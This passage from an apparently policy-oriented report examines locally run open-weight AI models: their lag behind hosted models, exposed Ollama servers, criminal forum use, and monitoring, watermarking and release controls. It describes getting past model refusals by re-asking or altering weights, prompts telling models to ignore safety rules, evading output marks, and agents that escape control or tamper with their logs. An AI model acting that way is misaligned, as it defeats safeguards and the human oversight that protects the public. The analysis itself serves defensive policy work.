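This is still much better evidence than Vinjam and Narukulla's estimate for business requests, which was based on speed. It also shows rapid improvement, from 23% of the same kinds of query handled by the best local model of 2023 to 71% by the best of 2025. Most ordinary chat could probably move to local machines without users noticing much difference, although surveys and download counts are a better guide to how many people have moved.

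### Why long tasks are harder

The 88.7% figure is for single questions, so it is a poor guide to how well agents perform, since they may take dozens of steps to complete a task. If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 88.7% of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole task, an agent would finish only about 9% of the time (0.887²⁰). An agent with a 99% success rate at each step, only about 10 points higher, would finish about 82% of the time.

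Real agents can notice some mistakes and try again, so the difference will usually be smaller. But AISI's results show a similar pattern, with GLM-5.2 further behind on the long simulated attack than on separate tasks. An agent's growing record of what it has done also takes up memory that a small machine needs for the model itself. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that a smaller experiment with multi-step tasks showed the same broad patterns as their main study, but they acknowledge that long conversations, agents and tool use make up a substantial part of real AI use and may behave differently.

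### When capability depends on computation per task

Developers increasingly improve results by having a model use more computation on each task, for example by writing out a longer chain of reasoning. This could keep the most capable uses in data centres even when the weights are public. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that using ten times as much computation per task can improve results as much as using three to ten times as much in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

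If most future progress came this way, anyone who downloaded a model would still have to pay for the computation that makes it powerful. Ord therefore expects open-weight models to become somewhat less useful and somewhat less dangerous.

The Lyptus study found that a model could complete longer hacking tasks when it was allowed more tokens. With a budget of two million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person 3.1 hours. With ten million, that rose to 10.5 hours, The Decoder reports. A home computer that wrote 50 tokens a second would need more than two days to write ten million. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack, which the same computer would need 23 days to write. These are upper estimates, because much of the budget goes on text the model reads, which is faster than writing. But a data centre can also run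 many copies of a model at once, while a home computer may struggle to run two.

Data centres also use less energy per request because they can process many at once. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that processing 64 requests together on data-centre hardware gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as processing them one by one. A person running a model at home would rarely get this gain, because they rarely have that many requests at the same time.

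Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective if the important computation moves from training to inference, because training works best with all the chips in one place, while inference is easy to spread over many sites. The work would still run on servers, but a small company in another country might own them. Cost would not keep many people out. According to AISI, a 100-million-token attack simulation cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's advertised prices, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

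The computation needed per task is also a weak barrier to someone who needs only a few good answers. A fraudster who wants a million personalised emails needs computation for each one, but someone seeking help with a chemical weapon could run a machine for weeks on one question. Ord warns that extra computation would let more models reach the level needed for such a task.

Distillation may then remove the barrier. A developer can use heavy computation to produce excellent answers, then train a new model to give similar answers directly. Google DeepMind did this repeatedly with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The finished program was rated 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 without searching, which was still professional level. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen AI companies repeat the process successfully with language models. If they learn to,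 abilities that now need a data centre could reach smaller machines after a further delay.

### How much time central monitoring buys

When local models lag behind hosted ones, a dangerous ability appears first where a provider can monitor its use. If hosted models reach the ability at time T and the lag is L, people can use it locally, without the provider's knowledge, from about T + L.

Suppose a closed model becomes able to carry out a new kind of cyberattack on 1 January 2027. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, people with a private server could do the same between May and August. If hacking ability becomes available on gaming cards as quickly as general ability did in 2025, anyone with a good gaming computer could do it between July 2027 and January 2028. Until May, the provider's monitoring covers everyone who can use the ability, unless someone steals the weights. After that, it covers fewer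 and fewer of the people who want to avoid being monitored.

AISI describes this period as preparation time for defenders. They can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, while the provider learns what misuse looks like. How much the time helps depends on how quickly defenders can make changes. A software company can fix a flaw in a week, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years can do little in six months.

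Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so attackers can exploit the flaw even when developers respond quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Open models' lag behind closed models no longer protects Firefox users from this method, so Firefox's developers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

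Monitoring gives no extra time to prepare for harm that older models can already assist. By mid-2025, a model running on a gaming card could match o1's science scores from December 2024. If a criminal needed only that level of ability, the time to prepare ended more than a year ago. Therefore, only uses that need recent advances still have to go through central providers, who can monitor them. That will remain true only if the leading models keep improving and local models still lag behind them.

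The lag also depends on what companies choose to release. Z.ai first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Chinese developers kept their best models closed for longer, the lag would grow even if their technology kept improving at the same pace.

### Whether benchmark scores support this

Several organisations using different tests have found a delay of months, rather than days or many years. This is fairly good evidence for the rough length of the delay, but weaker evidence for any particular number.

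The lag differs widely between skills, so a single figure for it can mislead. In Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Three leading models scored within one percentage point of each other on CyberGym, which may mean that the test has become too easy to separate them.

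Some errors make the lag between the best models and those that run on local hardware look too short. If developers train their models with public tests in mind, high scores may not carry over to unfamiliar work. Epoch's study of gaming cards assumed models were compressed to 4 bits per parameter to estimate which would fit, but took their scores from leaderboards and developers, which may have tested uncompressed versions.

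Other errors make it look too long. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, whereas a determined user could retrain one for a particular kind of attack. Safeguards had little effect, as V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but AISI got round this by asking again.

Average scores are also a poor guide to when a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a closed model succeeds at an attack in 50% of attempts and a local model in only 10%. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, seven attempts with the local model give a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷). The local model is therefore already nearly as dangerous for attacks that allow retries, though slower, but much less dangerous for attacks that allow only one attempt.

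AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open models would have matched it between August and November. A more direct test would be to run the tasks that alarmed AISI in April on compressed models on a 32 GB card every month, and record the date when one first succeeds.

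## What field studies show about locally run models

Test scores show what a model on private hardware can do, but not who runs it or what they use it for. Researchers have tried to find out by scanning the internet for such models, reading criminal forums and interviewing security experts. They can observe only local use that leaves a trace outside the owner's machine, so all their figures have large gaps.

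### A scan for exposed models

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelLABS, the research team of a security company, reports that SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 machines opened this way in 130 countries over 293 days.

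Far fewer hosts were available at any one time. More than a third appeared only once in the 7.23 million observations. Just 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times, and these accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. About 5,000 hosts were both highly capable and online 87% of the time on average, and these would mainly interest someone looking for a dependable supply of free AI.

The scan also misses most of what people usually mean by local use. It could not find Ollama users who kept the default setting, or anyone running a model with a different program. Nobody knows how many such people there are for each exposed host, so the scan's total cannot be used to estimate how many people run models locally. Criminals who wanted privacy would also have good reason to keep the default. The scan is therefore better evidence of how many people leave a model open to strangers, deliberately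 or by mistake, than of how many run one.

Many of the exposed hosts were outside people's homes. SentinelLABS placed 56% on the networks of fixed-line telecommunications companies, which include home internet providers. Under a different grouping, 32% were on telecommunications or residential networks and another 32% were with the largest cloud companies. A compute provider could therefore still act on the cloud hosts.

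The label for the type of network was blank for 16 to 19% of hosts, depending on the method, which means that the researchers could not classify those networks from outside. SentinelLABS goes too far in describing nearly a fifth of the hosts as anonymous on this basis, because the internet provider may still know which customer was using the address, and a court could order it to hand over the name.

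About 48% of hosts advertised "tool calling", which lets a model use other software to run a command or open a file. An intruder could do much more damage with such a host than with one that only writes text. But the researchers got this figure by querying each host for the features its model supported, which does not show that the owner had connected any tools.

Evidence of actual misuse is thin. The researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, for about a quarter of the models. According to *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, they judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harm. That is about 2% of all the models they observed. At least 201 hosts used a standard prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The scan did not record what anyone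 asked the models, so it does not show how many people used these opportunities for misuse.

Unusually, the person misusing an exposed model doesn't need to own the hardware. A stranger can use someone else's computer to write a million spam emails while the owner pays for the electricity. If the model can also use the internet, the stranger's traffic may appear to come from an ordinary household, which many websites trust more than a data centre. No model provider monitors this use, and an owner who left the machine open by mistake probably doesn't either.

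### Scattered machines with the same weaknesses

The hosts were on more than 4,000 separate networks, but most ran models from a few developers. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 were the three most common families in every count SentinelLABS made. Formats that compress models to 4 bits per parameter made up 72% of those observed, and one format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of hosts. People choose the same formats because they face the same memory limits. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which fits on a gaming graphics card.

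A method for making models in that format misbehave might work on about 84,000 of these hosts. The hosts have thousands of owners, but a flaw in a popular format would still be a common-cause failure. So would a flaw in Ollama itself, which every host in the study ran because the researchers searched only for Ollama hosts.

The damage from such a failure would probably spread more slowly than it did with CrowdStrike's faulty update, because an attacker would have to reach each machine separately, and machines closed to the internet would be harder to reach. Repairs would also be slower than after a cloud outage. A model provider can fix its service for every customer at once, but each Ollama owner has to install a new version, and some will never hear about the problem.

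SentinelLABS calls this pattern a "governance inversion", in which responsibility is spread across thousands of owners while everyone depends on a few developers. A regulator who cannot supervise the owners may therefore still be able to influence what the developers release.

### What criminals say about running their own models

Criminal forums are the main source on whether people who misuse AI prefer local models. Early evidence suggests that they liked the idea of local models more than the results. *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an academic study of 163 discussions on 21 forums from January to July 2025. Of the discussions that mentioned legal AI products, 52.5% mentioned ChatGPT. Forum members valued local models for their privacy and looser restrictions, but several said that adapting one took a long time even with expensive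 gaming graphics cards.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a much larger collection of about 98,000 discussions from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They found that from late 2024 forum members had increasing trouble getting round the restrictions on hosted models, and new methods usually stopped working within days. Members then began sharing methods for models they could run offline, because a downloaded model never changes and a method that works on it once will keep working. But members found these models much less useful, as well as slow and demanding to run. The researchers conclude that providers' restrictions make it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale.

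Check Point Research found the same disappointment with local models in January and February 2026. Forum members estimated that a good private system would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train. A seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Check Point Research also cites a test by the developers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security tool. In that test, leading commercial models consistently wrote attack code that compiled, while code from local models was often broken. The commercial models cost about three cents per software flaw.

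Some of this disappointment may already be out of date. Check Point Research saw forum members installing models that included 2023 versions of WizardLM and OpenHermes. The failures of those models are weak evidence about the best open models of 2026. AISI found that these newer models were only 4 to 7 months behind the leading models at hacking, although they need a server to run.

Later reports suggest a change, at least among skilled criminals. The security company Bitsight studied 16 forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek "climbed sharply", though it gives no figure. Members of Russian and Chinese forums ranked models by how readily they complied with requests, and some members altered models to stop them refusing.

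Flashpoint's *Cybercrime at Machine Speed* (2026) goes further and claims that criminals are moving from public forums to models on their own private servers. Flashpoint counted more than 22 million posts about illicit uses of AI in the first half of the year, but published no count of people running local models. The claim is also hard to test, because if criminals who run their own models stop discussing them, a quiet forum could mean that private use is growing or that interest is fading. Flashpoint sells access to its monitoring of closed criminal groups, so it benefits if customers believe that public sources are no longer enough.

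Hosted models still attract interest on underground forums. In Bitsight's study, getting round their restrictions remained the most popular AI topic, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters. *Dark AI*, by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, examined more than 7,400 underground posts about AI and found that over 77% were about avoiding the restrictions on public models. But forum posts only show what people discuss, and someone with a working private model has little need to ask for help.

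### Between hosted and local

Much of what criminals call private AI runs on someone else's server. The skilled forum members in Bitsight's study ran open-weight models on rented machines, so a compute provider could still close their accounts. Beginners can rent a finished service instead. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes one called Luciferus, which its seller advertised for $35 to $75 a month. Researchers at the security company Sophos asked Luciferus for a program to control another computer remotely, and it wrote the code. They thought, with low confidence, that it was based on Alibaba's Qwen.

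Customers of services that sell AI for hacking may get less than they pay for. Researchers found that one such service, WormGPT, used Mistral-7B, an ordinary open model small enough for a laptop, according to *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Ведомости. Only about 200 of the service's more than 4,000 accounts had a paid subscription. An analyst told the newspaper that a ready-made service can still cost less than the computing power needed to run a powerful model oneself.

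These services keep the same kind of central records that their customers wanted to avoid. Help Net Security reports that a breach of WormGPT earlier in 2026 exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users. (Several sellers have used the name, so this may not be the service with 4,000 accounts.) A criminal who leaves a large AI company to avoid its logs may end up trusting an anonymous seller who also keeps them, and police could learn a lot by seizing one server.

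Other criminals run models on large companies' hardware without paying for it. Google's threat analysts have seen hacking groups break into businesses' cloud servers and install their own models there, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. In one case the intruders were a Chinese espionage group. No model provider sees the requests sent to these models, but the victim may notice the bill, and the metadata that the compute provider routinely collects could show a sudden heavy workload.

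Sellers offer access to OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models through stolen accounts at discounts of up to 97%, and some promise a free replacement if the provider closes the account. The provider can still read the requests and use its records to recognise an attack, but the account is in the victim's name, so the records are much less useful for finding the attacker.

### Employees and local models

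Employees may also run local models at work without permission. No independent survey appears to have measured how many do. The available figures come mainly from security companies and describe hosted tools. Check Point Research reports that the average employee sent 69 prompts a month in early 2026, and that one prompt in 31 carried a high risk of leaking sensitive data to an outside service. Products that inspect prompts leaving the office network would miss those sent to a model on an employee's laptop.

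A company could get a rough count of locally run models by listing the programs installed on the computers it manages, though this would miss personal laptops. To compare companies, researchers would need such lists from many of them, along with anonymous questionnaires, since employees who broke the rules have a reason not to admit it to their employer.

Many people have good reasons to run a model locally. Hughes and colleagues themselves ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b locally to sort their 98,000 forum discussions without sending the data to anyone else. The sorting took four days. About 80% of the discussions it marked as relevant were relevant, but it almost always chose the wrong category within the topic. A lawyer or doctor might accept similar errors to keep files confidential. Rules that treated local use as suspicious would affect these users too.

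### Traces that outsiders can look for

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed experts about AI agents that escape human control, not people who misuse AI, but both leave some of the same traces. Only four of the 14 interviews covered hardware and network traces.

The experts favoured detecting agents by their traffic to the companies that run leading models. One expert, a cybersecurity director, called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The director estimated that a leading model needs at least 8 to 16 specialised chips, and that some designs need 72 or more. An agent that depends on a leading model therefore has to keep contacting a few data centres, however well it hides in other ways.

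Bollinger and colleagues prioritise this signal but rate its feasibility as only medium. Another expert, who had spent years trying to flag unusual behaviour on servers and in browsers automatically, said that "we never really succeeded at that" and that lists of known attack patterns compiled by people had worked better.

The signal disappears when the model runs on the same machine as the agent. The ratings in this table are from Bollinger and colleagues, and the last column is based on their account of fully local agents.

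| Trace | How feasible it is to collect | How valuable it is | Does it survive if the model is local? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users post | High | High | Only if the owner posts them |
| Traffic to model providers | Medium | High | No |
| Unexpected connections, or copies on other machines | Low without regulatory access | High | Only if the agent contacts other machines |
| Activity in public code collections | High | Medium | Only if the agent's code ends up there |
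| Reports to incident databases | High | Medium | Yes, if someone notices and reports the harm |

One expert pointed out that an agent on a personal computer uses the same browser and internet connection as its owner, so an outsider cannot tell the agent from the owner. When such an agent causes trouble, a report from someone who dealt with it may be the only outside record. But no government or company has committed to investigating the reports sent to existing databases.

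Several experts were not very worried about this gap. One said that models running on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 had "extremely limited" reasoning, and expected rising memory prices to push more people towards the cloud. These are a few people's impressions, and they seem inconsistent with Epoch AI's finding that models on a gaming card were roughly a year or less behind the leading models. The difference may be due to the long tasks that agents have to complete. Criminals who rent or hijack servers don't face the same hardware limits.

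### When stricter monitoring catches less

Stricter monitoring can reduce the amount of misuse detected if people respond by moving to local models. Suppose 90% of misuse happens on hosted services and 10% on local models. If providers detect half of the hosted misuse and nobody detects local misuse, 45% of all misuse is detected.

The providers then introduce stricter monitoring that detects 80% of hosted misuse. In response, a share d of the people misusing hosted models moves to local ones. The share of all misuse that the providers catch is now

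0.9 × (1 − d) × 0.8

| Hosted misusers who move | Caught | Missed on hosted services | Missed on local models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| 20% | 57.6% | 14.4% | 28% |
| 37.5% | 45% | 11.3% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 36% | 9% | 55% |

The stricter monitoring therefore catches more misuse only if fewer than 37.5% of the people misusing hosted models move. In general, the break-even share is 1 minus the ratio of the old detection rate to the new one, so it does not depend on how much misuse was hosted to begin with. Small improvements are the easiest to cancel out. If the providers raised detection only from 50% to 60%, the gain would disappear if one misuser in six left.

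The break-even share also depends on who leaves. If everyone who leaves would otherwise have been caught, it falls from 37.5% to 30%. If the first to leave are the careful people whom the new monitoring would have missed anyway, it rises to 50%, because the providers lose no detections when those people go.

However, total damage can fall even when providers catch fewer people, because local models may be less useful for misuse. Suppose each person who moves to a local model can do only half as much damage as before, and detection prevents all damage. Under the old monitoring, undetected misuse caused 55 units of damage, 45 on hosted services and 10 on local models. If half of the hosted misusers move, the total falls to 41.5 units: 9 from those who stay and escape detection, 22.5 from those who move, and the original 10. If every hosted misuser moved, the total would return to 55.

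This benefit shrinks as local models improve. If local models can already assist a kind of misuse as well as hosted ones, misusers lose no ability by switching to a local model, and the 37.5% limit applies in full. A provider could reasonably monitor strictly for attacks that need the newest models and be more cautious about intrusive monitoring for simple fraud.

Nobody has measured how many people move from hosted models to local ones. The closest evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues, who observed discussion turning to offline models after hosted ones became harder to misuse. But the members' complaints suggest that many tried local models without settling on them. Cisco Talos, a security research team, describes a hacker who switched from a model that kept refusing to an uncensored one that did the work, but does not say whether the second model ran locally. Others switch to a less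 restrictive provider or buy a stolen account, so their requests stay on hosted services.

A provider could learn more by applying a stricter filter to some accounts first and comparing them with the rest. If suspicious requests fell much more in the first group, the provider would know that the filter had changed people's behaviour, but not whether they had stopped, switched to a competitor or downloaded a model.

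### Logging on the device

The most direct substitute for a provider's log is a log on the user's machine. An operating system can record which files a program opens, which other programs it starts and where it connects. Bollinger and colleagues note that these records can remain reliable even if an AI agent tampers with its own logs. But whoever controls the operating system can turn the recording off.

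Device logging therefore works best when the owner and the user are different people. An employer can log what happens on company laptops, and a university can do the same on shared computers. Logging could also help an honest owner discover that an agent had misbehaved, but it would do almost nothing against someone who buys a computer to misuse it.

Under one proposal, developers would voluntarily send logs from their local agents to a shared database, where analysts could notice a fault that affected many honest users. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users would not contribute, so finding little misuse in the database would not show that misuse was rare.

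Logging on a personal computer could intrude on privacy more than hosted monitoring does, because the computer also holds its owner's letters, photographs and medical records. Even a narrow log can reveal a lot. Cisco Talos reconstructed entire criminal projects from the prompts that hosted AI tools had saved on their users' devices, and a burglar or a jealous spouse could read an innocent person's log in the same way. Requiring manufacturers to build logging into the hardware would make it harder to remove, but it would also put every new computer under surveillance and would not cover those already sold.

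### Marks on what a model produces

Another approach is to have AI software label its output, so that websites and email recipients can tell a machine produced it. Bollinger and colleagues discuss tags that would identify messages from AI agents. A developer can also hide a mark in the text by making the model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern a detector can recognise.

The owner of a local model can change the program that adds the label or chooses the words. Someone could also ask an unmarked model to rephrase the text. Marks could help people identify AI text from users who leave the settings alone, but a missing mark would be no evidence that a person wrote something.

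A mark that only labels content as AI-made reveals little about the user. A mark that identified the device would help investigators more, but it would also let a government trace an anonymous critic who had used a model to correct their grammar.

### Controls at release

A developer has the most control before it publishes a model's weights. It can test what the model might help people do, leave dangerous material out of the training data, delay publication or decide not to publish. Newsmax reports that Microsoft says its pre-release tests cover the risks of models that people host themselves, expose to the internet and connect to tools.

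Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers much less protection once people can modify the model. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of 8,608 altered models on Hugging Face, which people had downloaded 43.1 million times in total. The original models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests and the altered ones with 80%. The number of users is unknown because one person can download a model many times, but the altered versions are easy to find.

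Sites that distribute models could remove the versions that people have altered for this purpose, which would make them harder for beginners to find. Local use is concentrated in a few model families, which would help the sites decide where to look. But anyone who already has a copy can keep it or upload it elsewhere. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and recommends strengthening defences instead. That argument is persuasive for models already in circulation, but less so for future models, because delaying criminals' access to them gives defenders time to prepare.

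Release controls don't require anyone to read private conversations. They mainly burden legitimate users, such as Hugging Face's investigators, who needed an open model when hosted ones refused to analyse the July attack. Making people prove their identity before downloading a model would also reduce privacy, since it would create a list of everyone who wanted to work without a provider watching.

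Safer default settings would have much smaller drawbacks. Ollama's developers could require a password whenever an owner opens the program to the internet. A determined owner could remove the requirement, but someone who exposed a machine by mistake would have no reason to. The password would keep strangers from using many of the hosts that SentinelLABS found, without recording what the owners do.

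### Acting on the harm itself

To cause harm, most people who misuse a local model eventually have to act outside their own computer, for example by sending phishing emails, breaking into a server or moving stolen money. Email companies, security teams and banks can detect these actions wherever the model runs. One of Bollinger and colleagues' experts recommended treating AI agents like human attackers for this reason, and another recommended concentrating on whether their output is harmful. Banks and email companies already do much of this monitoring, so it requires little new surveillance.

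This approach is limited as a form of oversight because it reveals little about AI. Check Point Research could analyse VoidLink without realising that an AI agent had written it. According to one expert, security teams responding to attacks don't record whether AI was involved, because knowing would not help them stop the attack. As a result, nobody can say what share of attacks involves AI, let alone local models. Adding the question to incident reports would take little effort, though the answer would often be "unknown".

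It also works only after somebody has started to act. The first few victims of phishing can warn thousands of others, but the first visible effect of a biological weapon might be an outbreak. Companies can still intervene earlier in such cases, because a model cannot supply the materials, and those that sell dangerous chemicals or made-to-order DNA can check who is buying.
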